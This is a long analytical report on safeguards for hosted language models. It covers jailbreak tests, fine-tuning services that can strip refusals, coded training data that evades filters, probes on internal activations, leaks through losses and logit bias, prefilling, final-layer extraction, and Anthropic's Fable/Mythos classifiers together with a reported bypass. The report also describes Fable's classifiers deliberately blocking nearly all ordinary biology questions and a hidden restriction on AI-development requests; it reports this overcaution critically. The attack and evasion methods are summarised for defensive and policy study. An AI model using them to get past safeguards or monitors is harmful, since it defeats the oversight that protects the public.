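The test also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, although the Institute's experts had broken GPT-5.5 in six hours and had found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round before launch. The lack of adaptive attacks probably explains much of this difference, and OpenAI's patches may explain some of it. FAR.AI presents its standard as a minimum, so failing it is a bad sign, but passing it doesn't make a model secure.

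The leaderboard included no open-weight models, but the researchers' methods give some idea of how convenient such models are. They used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights are public, to write many of the harmful requests and collect examples of harmful answers. They also chose open models to rate the requests because private ones often refused.

FAR.AI points out that an attacker turned away by one service will probably try others, so the protection of dangerous knowledge depends heavily on the least protected capable model that attackers can access. A company's strong safeguards still prevent misuse of its own model, and they matter most when that model can do something that no less protected model can.

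### Whether more capable models are harder to break

Davies recalls an early expectation that models would become hard to jailbreak once they were intelligent enough to understand what an attacker was doing. If so, human red-teamers would find fewer and fewer jailbreaks as models improved, even if companies added no new defences.

The available data give little support to the idea that greater capability explains robustness to attack. The Institute used results from a public competition, run with Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). It compared the success rate of attacks against each model with the model's score on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. The $R^2$ was 0.097, so a straight-line relationship with capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. More capable models tended to be slightly more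 robust, but the effect was tiny compared with the fortyfold increase in attack time between the two systems released six months apart.

The correlation covers models from six companies, each with its own defences, and those differences could hide a real benefit from capability within any one company's models. GPT-5.2 was much more robust than GPT-4.1 in Hong and colleagues' experiment, but OpenAI may also have changed the safety training, so the comparison can't show whether greater capability was responsible. The competition also tested agents on many kinds of harmful request and did not focus on the biological questions that companies guard against most carefully.

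A company's newer model may resist jailbreaks better in some areas but not in others. In Timm and colleagues' comparison of Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5, the number of expert-chosen universal jailbreaks for biology fell from 10 to zero. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. The drop in biology therefore looks like the result of targeted work rather than a general gain from greater intelligence.

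Greater capability can help the attacker. Some attacks failed on the small open models in Hong and colleagues' study only because the models could not follow the reworked requests. A more capable model might have understood and answered them. The Institute describes a related problem with classifiers, which are often less capable than the models they monitor. If a model can communicate with an attacker in a language or code that the classifier can't read, the classifier becomes less effective.

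Human red-teamers may come to find fewer ways past the safeguards of the best-defended services. Experts already need hours to get some requests past safeguards when the same requests once took minutes, and human testers had only one complete success against Anthropic's classifiers in thousands of hours of work. But the Institute attributes such gains mainly to investment in defences, which a company with a highly capable model can still neglect. An automated attack also later got through the same classifiers, so fewer successes by human testers would be poor evidence that a service has become safe.

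## Fine-tuning services and other interface features that widen access

The experts who attacked hosted models could only send text and read replies. Some services also let customers train a private copy of the model, see the probability of each token, or write the beginning of the model's answer. The weights stay on the provider's computers, but these features give customers some of the influence and information that keeping the weights secret was meant to withhold.

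### Changing weights without seeing them

A fine-tuning customer never handles the model's weights. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of at least 10 prompts with the desired replies, chooses a base model and starts a training job. OpenAI adjusts the weights and gives the customer a name for the new model, which the customer can use like any other. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Google also lets customers set the number of passes over the data, the size of each adjustment, and roughly how many weights the training can change.

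A fine-tuning service lets customers use, under the provider's supervision, the same operation that restored most of the lost knowledge in the unlearned Llama models. A policy brief from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI (2024), reported that fine-tuning a model through OpenAI's service on 10 examples, for $0.20, overrode many of its guardrails. The model then complied with kinds of requests that the examples had not covered. The researchers concluded that the training had removed a general barrier rather than taught the model new bad behaviour.

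A customer of a fine-tuning service has much less freedom than someone with the weights, because the provider can inspect the training data before fine-tuning and every request afterwards. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) therefore treats these services as a narrower target than published weights. The size of the difference depends on how well the provider's checks work.

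### Checks before, during and after training

Providers usually start by screening the training data. In documentation from March 2025, Microsoft says that a training job fails if the file contains harmful content above a set severity, and that the customer receives a message naming the category. OpenAI also blocks files with too many examples that violate its policies. One customer reported in a forum thread, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, that OpenAI had blocked a file that its public moderation tool hadn't flagged. If so, the private screen is stricter than the public tool or checks for other things. That makes it harder for attackers to test a file before uploading it, and for honest customers to find out what to fix.

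A more basic weakness of screening is that it checks the text itself, not how training on the text will change the model. For example, the biology papers that restored suppressed knowledge in the Llama models contained nothing hazardous for a filter to catch.

The provider also controls the training, so it can try to preserve refusal while the customer's data changes the rest of the model's behaviour. The simplest way is to mix examples of safe behaviour into the customer's file. More specialised methods use the fact that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that further into a harmful reply, a safety-trained model's token probabilities are almost the same as those of a model without such training.

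This suggests two remedies. A developer can train the original model to return to a refusal even after it has begun a harmful answer, so that its safety no longer depends on the opening words. The provider can also penalise large changes to the probabilities of the first few tokens during the customer's training. The first method made models considerably more robust without making them less useful. The second did poorly when the customer's examples were harmful, and some attacks using only harmless examples also got past it.

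Finally, the provider can test the finished model before releasing it to the customer. Microsoft and OpenAI both do this. According to the log of one OpenAI job in 2025, about 42 minutes of training were followed by 13 minutes of testing against the company's usage policies. Such a test can only find behaviour that its questions bring out. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a model may look entirely benign under evaluation and reveal dangerous abilities only in response to a trigger that the attacker knows.

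Tests can also reject honest customers' models. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer said a model had failed OpenAI's test even though it was trained on the same data and with the same settings as an earlier model that had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

According to the survey by Li and colleagues, researchers have repeatedly used commercial fine-tuning services to produce models without working safeguards, sometimes despite several layers of checks.

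### Ordinary data and GPT-4o-mini

The checks seem to work better when nobody is trying to defeat them. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They used 14,624 everyday question-and-answer pairs from each of two public datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with no questions about safety. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled.

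Both open models became substantially more harmful after training on either collection. The size of the increase varied by chance. Five versions of the Llama model that differed only in the random seed used for training on Dolly fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests after four passes over the data.

GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, fulfilled fewer unsafe requests on average after fine-tuning, although the results again varied a lot between runs. Fraser and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that OpenAI had built guardrails into the service. They couldn't tell whether the improvement came from the training or from filtering when the model was used, because OpenAI doesn't disclose what it does at either stage.

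In a further experiment, the team trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, and its harmfulness rose far less than when they used answers people had written. This suggests that when ordinary data does damage, most of the harm comes from the new material rather than the mechanics of training. That is awkward for providers, because their customers want to teach a model something new.

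The result for GPT-4o-mini is reassuring about accidental damage to safety training but is weak evidence about deliberate attacks, since the team used only harmless data. Counting refusals would also miss a change in the few answers that the model did give. On requests for hate speech, the fine-tuned versions sometimes produced threats and insults, which the original never did.

Partway through the study, OpenAI flagged the team's account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because ten of the test questions asked for it. The researchers dropped those questions for the rest of the tests. Someone running a downloaded model would not have received this warning.

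### Reading the model's internal signals

Screening fails when an attacker disguises harmful material in a code that the model learns during training, because the training file and the attacker's later requests look harmless to both human reviewers and filters. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* tests a defence that monitors the model's internal activations instead of the text. The model has to interpret a coded request to answer it, so its activations may show that the request is harmful even if the wording doesn't.

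The monitor is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads signals from one layer of the network:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of signals at the last token of the input. The probe learns the multipliers $w$ and the constant $b$ from examples, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a score $p$ between 0 and 1. A provider could block requests above one threshold and send less certain cases for review. The calculation needs almost no compute beyond what the model already uses.

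The researchers trained a single probe on signals from eight fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, four harmless and four trained to answer coded harmful requests. They tested the probe on seven codes, including three not used in its training, and compared it with three other monitors. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results for each code.

| Monitor | Harmful requests detected, average of seven codes | Worst code | Lowest accuracy on harmless fine-tuned models |
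|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | Under 0.1% | 0% | 65.9% |
| A separate, trusted model | 89.5% | 45.8% | 83.0% |
| The fine-tuned model checking itself | 96.4% | 87.4% | 86.0% |
| Probe on internal signals | 99.4% | 96.8% | 99.6% |

The moderation filter was almost useless here because it looks for harmful wording and found none. The trusted model, a version of Claude, caught everything in five of the codes. In another code, which produces ordinary-looking text, it missed more than half of the requests, even though its prompt included instructions to watch for codes and examples of them. The fine-tuned model did better because it had been trained on the code, but a provider can't rely on it because the attacker supplied its training data and could have trained it to approve everything.

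The last column only approximates a false-alarm rate, because the researchers tested the harmless models on both ordinary questions and some openly harmful ones, and the accuracy figures appear to combine the two. They describe the probe's false alarms as "low to moderate". The rate depends on where the provider sets the threshold, and even a fraction of a percent would be noticeable on a service with millions of honest requests.

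With the worst code, the probe missed 3.2% of harmful requests, or about one in 31. If the misses were random, an attacker who could keep trying would get through fairly soon. Suspending the account after the first few detections would make that much harder, so the probe is more useful combined with bans than alone.

The researchers acknowledge that they didn't try to design training data that would fool the probe, which is what a capable attacker would do next, and that they tested only some codes and some kinds of harmful behaviour. They left out two more secure codes because the model couldn't learn to write harmful answers in them, but they expect later models to manage harder ones. They could also detect harm from at least 100 independent patterns in the signals, so a probe that follows one pattern could miss harm that shows up in another.

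A probe trained only on plain harmful requests was poor at recognising coded ones, but adding a single family of codes to its training examples improved it greatly. A provider would probably have to keep adding examples as attackers found new ways to disguise requests.

The probe works only while the provider runs the fine-tuned model and can read its signals on every request. Like any other classifier, it therefore offers no protection once the weights are public.

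### What probabilities and training losses reveal

Token probabilities help an attacker refine a request that the model still refuses. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* found that access to these probabilities has let query-only attacks do as well as weight-access attacks on older models.

Withdrawing the probabilities from ordinary replies may not be enough if the same company runs a fine-tuning service. Such services commonly report a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the example replies. For a reply of $n$ tokens, the usual formula is

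$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position $i$. The loss is therefore the same information in condensed form. OpenAI's guide shows a sample result with a validation loss of 0.134, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 87% per token.

Customers need the training loss to tell whether training is working and when to stop. An attacker can also use it to learn how likely the model is to produce a particular text. Li and colleagues report in their survey that researchers used losses from Google's service in this way to prepare attacks on Gemini models whose weights they had never seen. An average over a large and varied file reveals much less than the loss on one short text, so the risk depends on how finely the service reports the loss and how much control the customer has over the training.

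Google responded by setting minimum values for the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, and for the batch size, the number of examples processed together. Li and colleagues point out that this fix makes the service less usable, because legitimate developers need fine control over training and detailed feedback about it. According to Google Cloud's current guide, customers can multiply the recommended learning rate, but the guide doesn't list batch size among the adjustable settings.

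### Starting the model's answer for it

Prefilling lets a customer write the opening words of a reply, which the model then continues. This gives an attacker influence over the reply rather than information about the model. Developers have used prefilling for ordinary purposes, such as making a reply begin in a format their software can read.

Letting a customer write the first few tokens of a reply is risky because a refusal would normally begin there. Anyone with the weights can always do this, because they choose the text the model continues. Customers of a hosted service can do it only if the provider allows it.

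A provider can therefore remove this weakness without retraining the model. The deeper safety training that Li and colleagues describe would address it in the model itself, so the protection would remain even if the weights became public, at least until someone retrained the model.

### Recovering one layer by query

Users can also recover some of the weights from probabilities. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models through the ordinary paid interface. They describe this as the first time anyone had extracted precise information of this kind from a deployed language model.

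The leak comes from the shape of the final layer. The network first condenses everything it has computed about the text into $d$ signals, written $h$. The last layer then turns them into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W h$$

The matrix $W$ holds the layer's weights, and $z$ is the list of scores from which the model computes its probabilities. In the Llama models that the team used for comparison, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens but $d$ is between 4,096 and 8,192. The scores can therefore vary in only $d$ independent ways, however many different texts go in. With enough replies, this pattern reveals $d$ and then the layer itself, in the form

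$$\tilde{W} = W G$$

where $G$ is an unknown matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. In other words, the attacker gets the right weights in a mixed-up form. After allowing for $G$, the recovered layers were almost identical to the real ones.

| OpenAI model | Value of $d$ | Cost of finding $d$ | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
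| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission and confirmed that the values of $d$ were correct, but asked the team not to publish the values for GPT-3.5. The team did not recover the whole layer for the last three models, to keep their weights secure, and deleted the data it had collected.

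The theft was less serious than its low cost suggests. In a Llama model with 7 billion weights, the final layer is 32,000 by 4,096, or about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-weight version, the share is about 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the steps between layers aren't simple multiplications. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, though it might help with other attacks. The layer alone isn't enough to run the model or retrain it to stop refusing.

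The attack was cheap because the interface offered both token probabilities and logit bias, a setting that lets customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Without the probabilities, the attack was still possible but cost about ten times as much. After the team reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Each of the defences that Carlini and colleagues discuss takes something from other customers:

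- Removing logit bias would end the attack in this form, but developers use the setting to keep replies within a fixed format or to imitate fine-tuning. A list of forbidden tokens would preserve only some of those uses.
- Forbidding customers from using logit bias and probabilities in the same request would raise the cost tenfold and still leave each feature available on its own.
- Adding noise to the scores would hide the pattern, at the risk of making the model less useful.
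- Limits on suspicious queries would have to cover all accounts together, since an attacker can open several. The provider would then have to keep and compare records of many customers' requests, with a cost to their privacy.

Recovering the layer took millions of queries even for the smallest model. A host can notice that much traffic.

### What providers still offer in late 2026

Stanford HAI says that in January 2024, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to. OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. On its deprecations page, OpenAI says that organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026. On July 2 it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027.

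The models OpenAI offered for fine-tuning were already behind its best. OpenAI lists only GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions GPT-5 as open to fine-tuning. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, 2027, eight days after the last day for new fine-tuning jobs.

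The closure will remove one route to OpenAI's private weights, but safety may not have been the motive. Tessl, a software company, links the closure to newer models that need less fine-tuning.

Google still lets customers change the weights of private Gemini models by fine-tuning them through Google Cloud. In July 2026, its cloud documentation used Gemini 3.5 Flash, a recent model, as its example for supervised tuning. The simpler Gemini API has had no tunable model since May 2025, although Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* said the company planned to bring the feature back.

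Anthropic has been withdrawing smaller features. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, does not accept prefilled answers, and Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can return an error when a developer uses one. Several newer models also reject custom sampling settings, which control how random the word choices are. Restricting these settings may have some safety value, because Carlini and colleagues suspected that unrestricted sampling settings could leak the same scores as logit bias. More random replies also made the fine-tuned Llama models slightly more harmful in Fraser and colleagues' tests.

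Developers commonly prefill the start of a model's answer to control its format. Anthropic's structured outputs can replace prefilling for this purpose, because they guarantee that a reply follows a format the developer specifies without letting the developer control how the answer begins. Anthropic made the feature generally available a week before it released Opus 4.6, but developers still have to rewrite existing software that relies on prefilling.

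Fine-tuning is harder to replace. It can give a small, cheap model some of a larger model's skill, and it can teach a style that instructions don't reliably produce. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who used a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters said that prompts and retrieved documents could not keep a personality consistent. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer asked whether the money spent on training had been wasted.

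Some of these customers may turn to open models, which they can train however they like. Fraser and colleagues' results suggest that even well-meaning users would then often end up with a less safe model. Training on ordinary data made both open models more harmful, and no provider would screen the data or test the result.

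## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, one model behind two sets of safeguards

When one hosted model resists attack better than another, the difference may come from the models or from the safeguards around them. Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos make these two causes easier to separate, because they are the same underlying model and Anthropic keeps its weights private. Anyone can use Fable, but its safeguards redirect many requests about computer security and biology. Mythos lacks some of those safeguards, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it.

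Anthropic first gave a model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders of important software. The programme began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, and by June Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic was cautious because the model could quickly write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write one for an already disclosed weakness in the core of Windows. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the existing partners.

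### How Fable handles a request

Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and requests that seem to be part of a distillation attempt. When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic argues that this fallback is a far better experience than a refusal. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't flag anything, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do.

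A fallback model adds protection only to the extent that it is less dangerous than the model it replaces. This may explain why Fable 5.2, released in November, still sends flagged security requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, although Anthropic now has Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored close to Mythos 5.2, with 67.6% against 76.3% on one cybersecurity test. On a protein-design test the scores were 82.6% and 85.1%, so sending biology requests to an Opus 5.5 without safeguards would withhold very little capability.

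At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure isn't the share of requests affected. If a classifier flagged one exchange in 2,000 at random, about 5% of sessions with 100 exchanges would contain a flag. The rate may also differ widely between users, with a virologist seeing the fallback throughout the day and someone drafting contracts never seeing it.

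Benchmarks give another estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance for ordinary users, since Mythos and Fable are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. On a test of scientific computing, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. The safeguards therefore lowered the scores by 5.1 and 0.7 points, even though the tests aren't meant to contain anything harmful.

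### Who can use Mythos, and with which safeguards lifted

Anthropic changed both Fable's safeguards and the rules for Mythos several times in five months.

| Date in 2026 | Fable's safeguards | Access to Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 (version 5) | Security, most biology and chemistry, and suspected distillation requests go to Opus 4.8 | Glasswing partners, with security safeguards lifted |
| July 1 (return after a suspension) | A new security classifier, with more false alarms in routine coding | A set of US organisations, with others to follow |
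| August 7 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks, but professional research still goes to Opus 5 | Biology access still in preparation |
| September 1 (version 5.1) | Users may look for software vulnerabilities, but not develop exploits for them | US organisations only, with separate programmes for security and life sciences |
| November 9 (version 5.2) | Strong security and biology safeguards remain | Organisations that apply through either programme |

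"Mythos" therefore covers several arrangements, each of which keeps some safeguards in place. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists safeguards designed for professional research and leaves all the others in place. Security teams apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which also covers some of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company recently expanded both programmes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) says Mythos 5.2 differs from Fable 5.2 only in having more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and security.

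Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days so it can catch attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. This includes traffic from business customers and from people who reach the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic says that it won't train models on the data and that it logs each time an employee views it.

Some businesses can't accept such storage. For them, Anthropic is preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that keeps the data on the customer's own cloud storage and monitors it automatically. By default, the customer does any human review, which should work well when an outsider has stolen an honest company's account but badly when the company itself is misusing the model. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention, so Anthropic has no stored record of their traffic to search for slow attacks.

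### The same model with and without classifiers

Anthropic has not published a test that runs identical attacks against Fable and Mythos. The best controlled evidence for the design comes from an earlier study, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which compared one private model with and without classifiers.

A constitution here is a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. It might permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid help with buying restricted chemicals. The researchers had a language model write both permitted and forbidden requests and replies, then translated, rephrased and disguised many of them to resemble real attacks. They trained two classifiers on the results, one for inputs and one for outputs.

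The output classifier has to work while the reply is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token it estimates $p_t$, the probability that the complete reply will turn out to be harmful, given the first $t$ tokens. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,L_{\text{next}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}(y, p_t)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and $T$ is the length of the reply. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is small when $p_t$ is close to $y$, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful reply as early as it can. $L_{\text{next}}$ measures how well it still predicts ordinary text, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term. In use, the service stops the reply as soon as $p_t$ passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks and interrupts more harmless answers.

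In automated tests with new jailbreaks aimed at chemical weapons, the model refused 14% of the attempts on its own and over 95% with the classifiers. The weights were private in both conditions, so the improvement came entirely from the classifiers. They also raised the refusal rate for real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Sharma and colleagues also paid people to attack an earlier prototype. They invited 405 people, of whom 183 were active, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Constitutional Classifiers*. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (range 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded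 model gives. One apparent success exploited a fault in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply.

The prototype that resisted thousands of hours of human attack also refused far more harmless requests than the later version did. The later version's low refusal figure comes with only automated tests of its resistance to attack. A public challenge in February 2025 showed that people could break these defences. In eight days, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with a guarded Claude model, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000 in rewards, and one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak.

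### Cheaper classifiers in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., January 2026) describes a successor. The older design's main weakness was that its output classifier checked the reply without the request, so a reply in disguised language could look harmless. The new "exchange" classifier checks both together. To save compute, the team then put a less demanding classifier in front of it, which passes on only the roughly 10% of traffic that looks suspicious. In the final version, this first classifier is a linear probe on the model's internal signals, like the one researchers tested against coded requests on fine-tuned models.

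The table counts attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Costs are relative to the older design.

| System | Serious attacks found | Queries by testers | Attacks per million queries | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 1.5 |
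| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | About 0.3 |

The improvement in robustness is less certain than the saving. If the first two systems were equally strong, a gap as large as 13 against 2 would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The two systems also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

The final version, with probes, used less than a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and had the lowest rate of successful attacks in the study. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

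Even a successful jailbreak can make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two kinds of disguise on a test of advanced science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. They don't rely on this loss, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### The attack that led to Fable's suspension

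Fable's classifiers extend this work to more subjects. Before launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a reward programme without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. In one partner's test, Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message security requests, whether or not they used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Single-message tests are easy, however, and some models that did well on them have failed in long conversations.

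*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit. On June 12, within three days of the launch, the US government responded to the reported bypass with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

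The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor, because several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks many probably harmless requests as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. On this account, the Amazon researchers got into the margin but did not reach anything dangerous.

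Anthropic nevertheless trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and said that government testers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, which can find the same vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's own tests. Unless Opus declines, the user therefore learns much the same thing from a different model. That matters little if the work was harmless, as Anthropic maintains, but the new classifier also causes more false alarms for honest programmers.

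The dispute was partly about what counts as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first point if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. Anthropic is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, all of which have a commercial interest in which jailbreaks count as serious.

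### Why the classifiers need private weights

The classifiers, the fallback and the stored records depend on software that Anthropic or a cloud partner controls. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without them, and would have freer use of it than any vetted Mythos customer. Only the model's own refusals would remain, and brief fine-tuning could probably remove those, as it did with the Llama 3 models.

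The loss could be serious. Mowshowitz cites a biology exercise from the 5.2 system card in which teams worked with Mythos for 16 hours. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk.

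Keeping the weights private also lets Anthropic change access and safeguards after release. It withdrew both models from all users in June, and in August it retrained the biology classifier without changing the model.

Keeping the weights private achieves much less by itself, as the 14% refusal rate without classifiers shows. The weights of Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 are also private, but that model has no classifiers that block security requests. In Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 and the company's other earlier publicly available models were easier to jailbreak than Fable 5.

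### Honest users who get blocked

The most common complaint about Fable is that it treats ordinary scientists as suspects. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback at launch "sometimes comically broad". Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it intentionally blocked almost all biology queries, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It also argues that harmful and useful biology are hard to tell apart. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

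The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mainly for health and educational questions. It did little for professional biologists, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. They had to wait for the life-sciences programme. By September, the programme had enrolled only its first participants, and Mythos was available only to organisations in the United States.

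Anthropic reports about 60% fewer security-related interventions per session in its coding tool with version 5.1. Part of that drop comes from a rule change that lets users search for vulnerabilities. The baseline is Fable 5's previous safeguards, which Anthropic had made stricter in July, so the improvement since launch may be smaller. Penetration testers still get an Opus model unless Anthropic has approved them for more access.

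### Vetting, stolen accounts and hidden rules

Vetting means judging the person rather than the request, which may be no easier. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The same skill could help them write a convincing application, particularly if a government gives them a real laboratory. Anthropic also approves organisations, and may know little about their employees.

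An attacker could instead steal the account of someone who passed. This risk grows with the number of customers, so a programme that is safe with 50 partners may be less safe after it expands. The real rate of account theft is unknown, but if each of 200 organisations had a 1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 87%.

Anthropic's launch announcement doesn't discuss stolen accounts, but two of the company's measures would limit the damage from one. A biologist's account keeps the security safeguards, so a thief wouldn't get a model with every safeguard removed. Anthropic also applied the 30-day retention rule to Mythos 5, which would help it notice when an account suddenly behaves differently, so that it can close the account.

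Users also can't see exactly where the limits are. At launch, Fable 5 restricted some requests about developing advanced AI models without telling users. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and at first defended it. After criticism, the company apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and made the restriction visible. According to Anthropic's revised system card, such requests now fall back to an Opus model, as with the other safeguards.

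When a fallback is visible, an honest user can rephrase the request, apply for access or use another model. An attacker can also see which attempts failed, and would learn more from the classifiers' exact rules. Sharma and colleagues published their research constitutions but, to protect the system, left out some details of the method. Anthropic has described Fable's forbidden areas in general terms and given examples. Outsiders can test the limits through a reward programme for security jailbreaks that Anthropic opened in July, but the programme only covers harmful requests that get through. A researcher whose harmless request was blocked has to rely on Anthropic's figures to know how common the mistake is.

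## Copying or rebuilding a capability without its weights

Anthropic can keep Claude's weights private and vet everyone who uses Mythos, but these measures cover only Anthropic's own models. Another developer might train a model on Claude's answers, or catch up after a few months. A coding agent might rebuild a specialised tool from its published description. People could then get the same capability elsewhere, even if the original weights stayed secret.

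### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

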